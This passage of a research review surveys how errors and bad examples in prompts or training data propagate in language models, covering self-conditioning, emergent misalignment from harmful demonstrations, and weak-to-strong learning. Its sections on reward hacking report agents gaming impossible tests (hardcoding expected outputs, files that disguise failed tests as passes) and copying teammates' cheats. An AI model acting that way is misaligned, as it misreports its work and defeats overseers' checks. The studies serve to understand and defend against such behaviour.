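
Most of these drafts came from other models, so the errors in them were not strictly the model's own. But GPT-OSS-20B also got worse over successive rounds of revising its own solutions. It did better with a majority vote among independent attempts, probably because a mistake in one attempt couldn't influence the others.

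The different results for Qwen3 may be due to what the history contained. In the running-total task, the history was a list of bare numbers that the model could ignore. The drafts contained whole arguments, and the instructions made the model read them closely.

### Checking, trimming and correcting the history

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their last total in every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up the space in its prompt, and its accuracy collapsed sooner than it did without them. Qwen3 with thinking hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

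Removing old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when its prompt contained only the most recent turns, and the shortest histories gave the best results. Some of the gain may have come from the shorter prompt rather than from hiding the mistakes. The method also suits this task unusually well, because each step requires only the last total and the next word. It would work poorly for programming, where new edits often depend on much earlier ones.

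Training can help too. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. Its accuracy after a wrong draft rose by 23 points on one set of competition problems and by 2 to 7 points on three others. Its accuracy was still below what the original model achieved without a draft, and the trained model made less use of correct drafts. Nam and colleagues made small models more robust by inserting mistakes into their training conversations, but this didn't reliably make the models better at correcting themselves over several attempts.

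A wrong answer can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 8B, with thinking off, keep a ledger of 400 records. Each output line included a count of the records so far, and the model got this count right on all 8,000 lines of 20 runs. Serval then repeated the runs with 10 added to one count in the model's history. In all 20, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 lines later. Under the scoring rule for the running total, those later lines would be correct because the model added one each time.

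When a reminder of the correct count came before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two lines. A block of irrelevant text before each message led to counting errors in 15 of 20 shorter runs, but in none when a reminder of the correct count followed the block. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder did not prevent the errors.

A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the right count and four stayed right until the end. The reminders came from a program that knew the true count, which a real system might not have.

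Serval also found that the model got worse at recognizing records it had already seen. Its error rate was more than ten times as high after line 200, even counting only lines with no earlier mistake in the run. This comparison rests on five late errors on each of two computers, and the later lines included harder cases. Still, it shows why a rising error rate isn't enough to establish self-conditioning.

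### Agents on realistic tasks

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed AI agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

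These figures are rough because whether a step was wrong is often a matter of judgment. A repeated mistake may also have a lasting cause, such as a misunderstanding of how the shop's search works. The agent might then make the same mistake even if its earlier attempts were hidden.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured the influence of earlier attempts more directly, in six small models that call software tools. All six became more likely to write a particular call after seeing it fail. When they always chose the most likely token, they wrote exactly the same call in 19% of cases after seeing it fail, compared with 0% before. Most of the increase came from the call's text being in the transcript. The error message did little to counteract the increase, and on one set of tasks slightly added to it.

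However, agents often recover. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of other types. Some types may be easier to fix, which would raise the first figure. But a transcript that contains a mistake and its correction also demonstrates how to correct it, so it may affect the model differently from a history of uncorrected mistakes.

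Data on whole tasks don't yet show whether agents become more error-prone as they work. The evaluation group METR compares agents' success rates with the time people need for the same tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's results fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis, concluding from newer analysis that failure rates fall as a task goes on. Falling failure rates would be surprising if self-conditioning were a major cause of failure.

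But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the success curve can't establish such a fall. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average success rate would suggest a failure rate of nearly 5% a minute over the first ten minutes, but only about 1% a minute between minutes 50 and 60. The apparent rate falls even though the true rate is constant within every task.

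Repeated runs of the same task show how much of the variation comes from some tasks being harder than others. After allowing for this, Zhao found signs that failure rates rose within tasks for all five leading models in METR's first data release. The result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. In the second release, the signs disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on. Even a real rise could have another cause, since a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent.

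## When the examples show misconduct

A model that reproduces swapped labels may have treated the swap as the task. That explanation is less convincing when the examples show an adviser recommending reckless investments, or a programmer rigging a test despite instructions to leave it alone. Current models can usually identify such behavior as wrong, so one might expect them not to copy it. The Codex evaluation raised a similar question about buggy code, but Codex may not have detected the bugs.

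### Bad advice

In emergent misalignment, which researchers first found in fine-tuning, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior can start to behave badly on unrelated questions. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that bad examples in a prompt can have the same effect without training. They explained it as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context, and found that the effect grew when they told the model to prioritize the context.

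Such prompts expose the model to harmful text and also present that text as an assistant's previous replies, leaving the model to write the next one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested the harmful text and the reply format separately. They used sets of eight harmful answers that gave either risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. One prompt presented the answers as demonstrations, each following a user's question. The other kept the answers word for word but presented them as document excerpts, without the questions.

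After each prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one of 64 questions. Of these, 35 were unrelated to money, danger, health, crime or a person in crisis. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response was misaligned. The table gives the average results for ten sets of answers on each subject.

| Subject of the harmful answers | Questions | Misaligned after demonstrations | Misaligned after documents |
|---|---|---|---|
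| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% |

The gap appeared with every set of answers. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced a response found almost the same difference.

One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases of the local language. None of the examples was about moving abroad, so Gemini can't have copied the advice to cut off contact. It seems to have picked up a general recklessness, much as Codex may have matched the quality of the code in its prompt without repeating particular bugs.

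### Behavior to continue or evidence to consult

A prompt can present text as behavior to continue or as evidence to consult, a difference Liu and colleagues call continuation framing. To find out which features of the prompt matter, they presented the same eight financial answers in several ways and collected 128 responses to each version.

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned responses |
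|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, marked as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, marked as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

The negative examples had the same question-and-answer layout as the demonstrations, so the layout alone doesn't cause the effect. A request to continue isn't enough either, since it produced no misaligned responses when Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of the same length.

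A model that gives bad advice when asked to continue in the style of bad advice isn't very surprising. The result for plain demonstrations is more informative because that prompt made no such request. One explanation is that the model infers what kind of assistant it is supposed to be. It would then learn much more from demonstrations, which are evidence about the author of the next reply, than from documents about somebody else.

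Two demonstrations of bad financial advice made about 41% of Gemini's responses misaligned. Eight had much the same effect, but with 64 the figure fell to 8%. This drop was unexpected because wrong labels usually have more influence as they accumulate. Gemini refused more often when the prompt was longer, perhaps because so much bad advice made the problem obvious. Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples in only one collection, so the particular examples they added may also have contributed.

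Models differ in whose behavior they will continue. Liu and colleagues placed harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a software tool, then asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini gave misaligned responses 45% to 52% of the time in both cases. Grok 4.1 did so in 35% of the conversations about finance and 19% of those about sports when the answers appeared as its own, but in at most 2% when they came from a tool.

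The effect is far from universal. Grok 4.1 showed an 11-point gap between financial demonstrations and documents, and Kimi K2.5 showed almost none. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses in either format, but each gave only 32 responses per condition. A model with a true misalignment rate of 5% would still have about a one-in-five chance of producing none in 32 independent responses.

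A higher-priority instruction can also block the effect. When the user's message contained harmful answers and a request to continue them, Gemini's misalignment rate was between 40% and 56%. The rate fell to zero in all four tests when a system message, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the application, described the material as untrusted evidence. Liu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to this defense.

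### Marking an example as wrong

A one-word label on a false claim can change how often a model follows it. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 500 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a claim that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5.5 chose that option 95.6% of the time when the claim was labeled "Instruction", 80.2% with "Reference" and 72.4% with no label, but only 11.4% with "Example".

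This can be reconciled with the Gemini results, in which examples had more influence than documents, because the examples were of different kinds. The "example" here was a bare claim about the answer, and the label can weaken such a claim by suggesting that it belongs to some other question. Gemini's demonstrations showed a way of answering, which can carry over from one question to another, so a series of them strengthens the pattern.

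Marking a training example as bad may do very little to stop a model from copying it. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on code with security flaws. Before training, 16.7% of the model's programs contained such flaws. This rose to 83.3% when the training data presented the code as correct, and to 76.7% when the data marked it as insecure and not for use.

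The model trained on the marked examples also reproduced the warnings in all of its outputs. Training with log loss encourages this, since the text to imitate was a warning followed by bad code. The reported percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each is based on only about 30 programs, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. Gemini responded very differently to negative examples, but the two experiments differed in both the model and the kind of misconduct.

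### Cheating in teams

In the bad-advice experiments, copying the examples did not help the model answer the question. A model has more incentive to copy a cheat, because the cheat helps it with the task it was given. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures reward hacking with programming problems whose tests no honest solution can pass. For example, the instructions might be to add two numbers, while one test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A program can pass only by cheating, such as by returning 5 for that one input.

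In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used these problems in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

In one experiment, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

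The difference between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The cheats came from the teams themselves, so agents were more likely to see one if their problem tempted agents to cheat anyway. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%, gpt-4.1 86% instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%. These effects are still very large for a single example of something the instructions prohibited.

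### Permission or method

Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission by showing that the team or its grader tolerates cheating. Or the record may supply a method, because a teammate's cheat is working code that passes a test that no program can pass without cheating.

The experiments tested each factor with and without the other. The table combines results from three of them, all with gpt-5.6-luna.

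| | No cheat in view | Teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| No information about acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% | 96% |

In the bottom right case, the record also labelled the cheat as accepted. Either factor can evidently produce cheating without the other. Seeing the cheat had the larger effect, 58 points compared with 38. The experiments differed in other small ways, so the exact effect sizes are less reliable than the pattern.

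Changing only the label isolates the effect of approval. When the record included an extra line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The code was the same, so the added line must have caused the drop. But the agents that still cheated had a method to copy without any approval of it. Most agents also copied cheats that were labelled as rejected from the start.

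In another experiment, an AI reviewer decided which submissions to accept. It rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Rejection may have a limited effect because agents can run the visible tests themselves and see that the cheat passes.

Both factors are a little more complicated than their names suggest. A teammate's cheat supplies a method, but it also shows that others cheat. The sentence about acceptance describes what the grader rewards without saying that cheating is allowed, so it may work as an incentive more than as permission.

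Some agents may also have taken the cheat as information about the task. Adding a note that the test was faulty roughly halved copying by two models, to 44% for gpt-4.1 and 32% for gpt-5.6-terra, although the method and the accepted label stayed the same. Without the note, these agents may have believed that the expected value was correct and their teammate had understood something they had missed. Copying would then be closer to learning an odd labelling rule than to knowingly breaking a rule. The note had less effect on gpt-5.6-luna, which still copied 81% of the time.

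Telling gpt-4.1 that the record was for information only lowered the share of agents that cheated only slightly, from 86% to 80%. A similar change almost eliminated Gemini's bad advice. The most likely reason is that a programmer who wants to pass a test can use a cheat from any source, whereas bad financial advice doesn't help someone answer a question about loneliness.

Many agents cited the accepted label as their reason for copying, which suggests they took it as permission. Written reasoning can leave out the real cause, though, so Vaid puts more weight on the label experiments. Vaid also trained a detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to recognize statements that cheating is permitted. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and explicit permission scores 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence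 that the label affects the model's internal activity.

### Misconduct that needs no instructions

A better test of permission is a rule that any model already knows how to break. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose office suppliers under an environmental regulation. The certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others, so a model could break the rule just by choosing a cheaper supplier.

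When the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined, compliance at the lowest level of enforcement rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the change was statistically significant for only two of the twelve models. Examples of what happens to others can affect rule-breaking even when they don't show how to break the rules. A fine also makes punishment seem more likely, so this result doesn't show that the models were following a social norm.

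Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, used impossible programming tasks like Vaid's, but their scripted teammate only described what it had done. In some teams it said it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did this. In others it said it had left the test failing and reported the problem, and in the rest it stayed silent. The experiment covered seven models and 420 teams, each with three agents and the scripted teammate.

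The average effect was much smaller than in Vaid's experiments. Agents cheated 62.9% of the time with a silent teammate, 66.2% with a cheating one and 55.7% with an honest one. But four of the seven models had almost no room to change in at least one direction, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated nearly every time and the two Claude models never did. The other three models together cheated 80% of the time with a silent teammate, 88% with a cheating one and 64% with an honest one.

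DeepSeek V4 Pro reacted most strongly. It cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one, so a good example can influence a model as much as a bad one. Kimi K3 cheated slightly less after the teammate admitted cheating. Many Kimi agents had already written a cheat before the message arrived, so it could do little to change their behavior.

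Some agents also repeated the teammate's excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal when the teammate had said so, compared with 3.4% when the teammate had said nothing. Some called it the "team norm". This supports the idea that agents took the teammate's words as permission, although an agent may have decided to cheat for another reason and then used the excuse.

The instructions help explain why so many of these agents cheated without any encouragement. Ozer and colleagues told the agents they had already failed three times and that the task would count as accepted once all the tests passed. The instructions banned changes to the test file but, unlike Vaid's, didn't explicitly ban writing code that recognized a particular test, so some of the agents may not have thought they were breaking a rule.

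### Warnings, new tasks and larger groups

Honest agents can reduce copying if they speak up in time. In Vaid's experiments, when the record didn't label the cheat, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In a similar test with one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

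A September 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues describes a similar failure in autonomous research swarms. According to Vaid, agents in the swarms reported a cheat to the group but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading.

Cheating can also carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on a first problem, 70% cheated on a second one whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The effect therefore seems to depend on the conversation itself. That conversation usually included the agent's own earlier cheat as well as its teammate's, so some of the effect may be self-conditioning.

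Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record had no labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents gave warnings, the final share was only 12%. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads can depend on the task.

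Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, give a formula that helps explain why. Suppose each agent sees k submissions that passed the grader, and one of them is a cheat. Let θ be the chance that the agent then submits a cheat of its own, and u the chance that it passes when it sees no cheats. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing submissions by about

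R = kθ/u

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five submissions in view and a 10% chance of copying, R is about 0.6 if agents solve 80% of the problems honestly, but about 1.7 if they solve only 30%. R is lower on easy problems because honest solutions replace the cheats in view sooner. No honest program could pass Vaid's tasks, so every accepted example was a cheat, and the conditions for spreading were about as favorable as they can be.

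*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an incident outside the laboratory in which an OpenAI agent justified continuing a cyberattack by pointing out that its peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that the agents may already have been inclined to cheat.

### Which models copy misconduct

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Neither Claude model in the scripted-teammate study cheated either, and both usually mentioned the teammate's cheating in their final reports. They had read the teammate's message in more than 90% of runs, so missing the bad example doesn't explain their behavior.

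Hu and colleagues found a different ranking. They trained small open models until the models learned to fool a weak grader, then showed the resulting code to stronger models as a reference for new problems. When the trick was a file that made failed tests look like passes, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 51.5% to 84.9% of submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%.

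GPT-5.5's low initial cheating rate may partly reflect how rarely it needed to cheat, so these figures don't necessarily mean that it is more honest. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it passed the weak grader and failed a strict one. This definition favors strong programmers because a correct solution couldn't count as cheating, even if the model had copied the file. When GPT-5.5 failed at first and received the error messages, it went on to cheat 14% to 25% of the time.

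The cheats also differed in how easy they were to recognize. Returning a special answer for one test is obviously cheating when the instructions prohibit it, but a file that changes how tests report their results can look like ordinary testing equipment. Hu and colleagues suggest that this resemblance made the second cheat easier to spread. Models were much less likely to copy a cruder trick that ended the program before the tests could fail. Claude Opus 4.7 copied it 15% to 19% of the time.

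The three studies also tested different versions of Claude. Opus 4.7, the oldest, copied the most, Opus 5 copied less, and Opus 5.5 did not copy at all. Better training might explain this trend, but nobody has tested all three on the same tasks, and Opus 5.5 faced only the kind of cheat that was easiest to recognize.

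## The same wrong labels in the prompt and in training

Most experiments on wrong examples test either prompting or training, and they differ in their models, tasks and errors. A few come closer to a fair comparison by using the same imperfect labels for both. The best known came from research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

### Learning from a weaker model

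Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

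In an image recognition test, for example, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% with the supervisor's labels and 74.9% with correct ones. With the supervisor's labels, it therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, or about 42%.

Their main tests used base models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. The share was about 10% for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and close to zero for chess puzzles with the weakest supervisors. But nearly every student did better than its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later also found that students did better than their supervisors on three question-answering tasks, with GPT-2 and a small Qwen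 model as supervisors.

The students still copied some of their supervisor's mistakes. A student that always gave the right answer would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. These students often agreed more than that, which is only possible if they shared some of its errors. They picked up more errors as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, although finding that moment requires correct labels.

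Larger students agreed with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since larger models have more capacity to imitate. But all the language tasks had only two possible answers, so when a student and its supervisor both got a question wrong, they had to give the same answer. A larger student knows more of the answers, so it would agree with fewer mistakes even if the training had no effect on it. The result shows that large students didn't simply become copies of their supervisors, but it doesn't show how many errors they learned from them.

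Copying also fell when the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%. But in one test in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student trained with such a term did worse than its supervisor.

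### Putting the weak labels in a prompt

For seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also prompted students with five examples labeled by the supervisor. Small students did poorly, but the largest did at least as well as after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence term was still generally the best method. The researchers suspect the tasks favored prompting, because the models had probably seen similar questions in pre-training.

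*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for a single pair of models. A weak 1.8-billion-parameter model judged whether answers to science questions were correct. The researchers used its judgments as labels to teach a 7-billion-parameter model, either by fine-tuning it on 5,000 of them or by putting five in a prompt. They then improved the labels by letting the weak model read background facts written by the larger model.

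| Accuracy of the weak labels | Student after fine-tuning | Student with five examples | Student with five examples and confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.6% | 82.6% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| 74.9% | 84.8% | 82.1% | 84.3% |

Five examples did almost as well as thousands, which suggests that the student could already produce most of the answers and needed the examples mainly to identify the task. Better labels improved fine-tuning by 2.2 points but the basic prompt by only 0.2. The small gain for the prompt is unsurprising, because its five examples would still include 1.3 wrong labels on average, down from 1.6.

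The scores gave the weak model's confidence in each label, so they could have helped the student discount doubtful examples. But the prompt with scores also included a warning that some examples might be wrong, which the basic prompt lacked, and that warning alone might explain the gain.

### The same 16 examples

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their 2023 study of in-context and supervised learning. They took 16 labelled examples and either put them in a model's prompt or fine-tuned the same model on them. They repeated this with three models, six text classification tasks and several proportions of wrong labels. The table gives the average macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights every class equally.

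| Model | Fine-tuned, all labels correct | Fine-tuned, all labels wrong | Prompted, all labels correct | Prompted, all labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 47.1 | 28.9 | 37.9 | 29.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 45.6 | 28.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| GPT-J | 44.8 | 25.4 | 47.3 | 29.4 |

Wrong labels did more damage in fine-tuning than in prompting for all three models. The difference was large for the two GPT-2 models but small for GPT-J, the largest model, which lost 19.4 points with fine-tuning and 17.9 with prompting.

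The averages combine tasks with opposite results. On tasks with three or more labels, GPT-J lost 30 points with fine-tuning and 20 with prompting. On tasks with two labels, it lost 9 points with fine-tuning and 16 with prompting. One guess is that prompting is more vulnerable than fine-tuning to consistent errors, such as flipped labels in a two-label task, but less vulnerable to scattered ones.

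The scores are too low to support that guess. On the two-way tasks, GPT-J scored 47 after fine-tuning on correct labels and 54 with correct labels in the prompt, while random guessing would score about 50. With every label in the prompt wrong, GPT-J scored 38. A model that learned the flipped rule could score that low, but a model that gave every text the same label would score even lower, about 33. Sixteen examples are also very few for fine-tuning, and leave little room for correct labels to offset wrong ones.

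*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) compares prompting with a hybrid of prompting and training. The hybrid starts with the numbers the model computes when it reads the demonstrations. It adjusts these numbers by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights, so that the model better predicts each demonstrated answer from the other demonstrations. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the hybrid did better than plain prompting even when up to 75% of the demonstrated answers were wrong.

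With four options, however, answers that are randomly wrong 75% of the time give no information about which option is right, because each option appears equally often. Any benefit at that level must come from something else, such as learning the format. Because the wrong answers had no pattern, the test shows how well each method works with noisy labels, but not whether it copies a consistent mistake.

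### Scattered errors and simple rules

Larger students agreed with fewer of a weak supervisor's mistakes, yet larger models are more likely to follow flipped labels in a prompt. The two kinds of error differ in how hard they are to learn. A short rule predicts every flipped label, so a better learner should find it sooner. A weak model's errors depend on which facts it never learned and which sentences confuse it, so the student would need to learn those limitations in detail to reproduce the errors on new questions. Most of the weak labels are also correct, so the majority usually agrees with the student's own prior, whereas flipped labels contradict it.

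Burns and colleagues tested part of this explanation with a very simple student, a linear classifier that used a language model's internal representations of science questions. They varied how easily it could imitate the supervisor:

- **Easy to imitate:** The supervisor was the same kind of classifier but used only some of the features, so the student could reproduce its every answer. The student did hardly any better than the supervisor and copied many of its errors.
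- **Impossible to imitate:** The researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student did much better than its labels.
- **Partly possible to imitate:** They added random flips to the answers of an imitable supervisor. The student got rid of most of the random errors and ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been without them.

As in other kinds of behavioral cloning, the random errors averaged out over about 13,000 labels, but the systematic ones remained.

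The researchers also fine-tuned language models on label sets with the same error rate but different kinds of errors. When the wrong labels were on the longest texts, the models learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a similar result for BERT, an older language model, which was robust to artificial label noise but did much worse with realistic errors that depend on the text.

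In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every question and asked the student what it thought. The student could then match its training labels just by repeating that answer. On average it recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the added answer. The student was also training on the weak labels, so this isn't ordinary in-context learning, but it shows that a capable student will copy errors when copying is the easiest way to fit the data.

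People's errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because language models have already learned to predict human writing, errors included. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that human supervision may work less well than their results suggest.

### Labels that fit together

Error structure also matters in prompts. The evidence comes from a method for labelling examples without any human labels, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of labels that a base model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set is

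α × Σ log P(label of example i | text of example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark two different answers to the same math problem as correct. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
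3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, sometimes keep it anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

Keeping some bad changes early lets the search escape a poor start. The check for contradictions stops the search from giving every example the same label, which would make each label very predictable.

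Suppose ten film reviews have their correct labels and the model predicts each label from the other nine reviews and their labels with a probability of 0.9. The sum of the logarithms is −1.1. If one label is wrong, the model might give it a probability of 0.1 and each of the others a slightly reduced probability of 0.85, which lowers the sum to −3.8. If all ten labels are flipped and the model predicts each with a probability of 0.7, the sum is −3.6. A completely reversed set can therefore score higher than a set with one mistake. The correct set scores higher than the reversed set in this example only because the model predicts labels better when they have their usual meanings.

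Llama models fine-tuned on labels from this search did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels. They scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0%, at recognizing true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and 77.0%, compared with 78.1%, at checking math solutions. At judging which of two chatbot replies was better, they scored 68.0%, while models fine-tuned on human annotators' labels scored 65.5%.

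The method fails when nothing points the model to the intended rule. Wen and colleagues tried it on pairs of poems where the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The labels it produced were no more accurate than random guesses, because neither the poems nor the instructions suggested that preference. A few demonstrations from the user might have conveyed the preference.

To test whether coherence matters apart from accuracy, they made a second set of labels that was just as accurate but had its errors in random places. Prompts with the original labels gave substantially better results than prompts with the second set. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, did the same with tasks such as predicting how most people in a country answer a survey question. They changed labels at random while keeping accuracy within half a percentage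 point of the original. For example, if 80 of 100 labels are right, correcting ten wrong ones and changing ten right ones to wrong still leaves 80 right.

The less coherent labels lowered accuracy by about 8 points on two sets of survey questions, one on national opinion and one on American political groups. On the national questions, they were no more useful than no examples. The loss was smaller for predicting which replies a type of user would prefer and for writing answers that represent a political group.

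This result differs from the experiments with linear classifiers, in which random errors did the least harm. One reason is the number of examples. A student can average out random errors over 13,000 training labels, but has much less chance to do so with a few dozen examples in a prompt. The coherent errors also came from different sources. In the classifier experiment, they came from a weaker supervisor and taught the student mistakes it could have avoided. The errors that remain after a search for coherence fit the model's own predictions, so it might well have made them anyway. Random errors conflict with those predictions and may lower the model's confidence in the rule behind the correct labels.

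Both studies compared only accuracy, so a model that did well with coherent labels may still have copied the errors in them.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory that covers both prompting and fine-tuning. They treat each as a way of predicting the next answer from the examples so far. The coherence of a set of answers is the logarithm of the probability of producing them all in turn:

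log P(first answer) + log P(second answer | first) + log P(third answer | first two) + …

The theory assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of real prompts. The paper proves that, among a family of methods that favor simple explanations, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior closest to the process that produced the true answers. A pretrained model is probably the best prior available. But if its training text contains a widespread misconception, the most coherent labels may contain it too.

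### Rewards for wrong answers

In reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the answer key. The key can contain errors, but the model doesn't imitate it directly, so a wrong answer in the key earns a reward only if the model happens to produce that same answer.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong answer active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. In the usual method, each solution's effect on training depends on

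(its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes eight solutions. Five reach the true answer, two reach the wrong answer in the key, and one reaches something else. The two that match the key get a value of about 1.7 and the other six get −0.6, so training discourages the correct solutions. If the model never gives the key's wrong answer, all eight rewards are zero and the problem doesn't discourage correct solutions.

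Even inactive errors reduced the benefit of training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 800 math problems. It averaged 44.5% on six math tests when 10% of the answers in the key were impossible for it to produce, 38.7% when 30% were, and 36.1% when 50% were. Without this training, it scored 24.8%.

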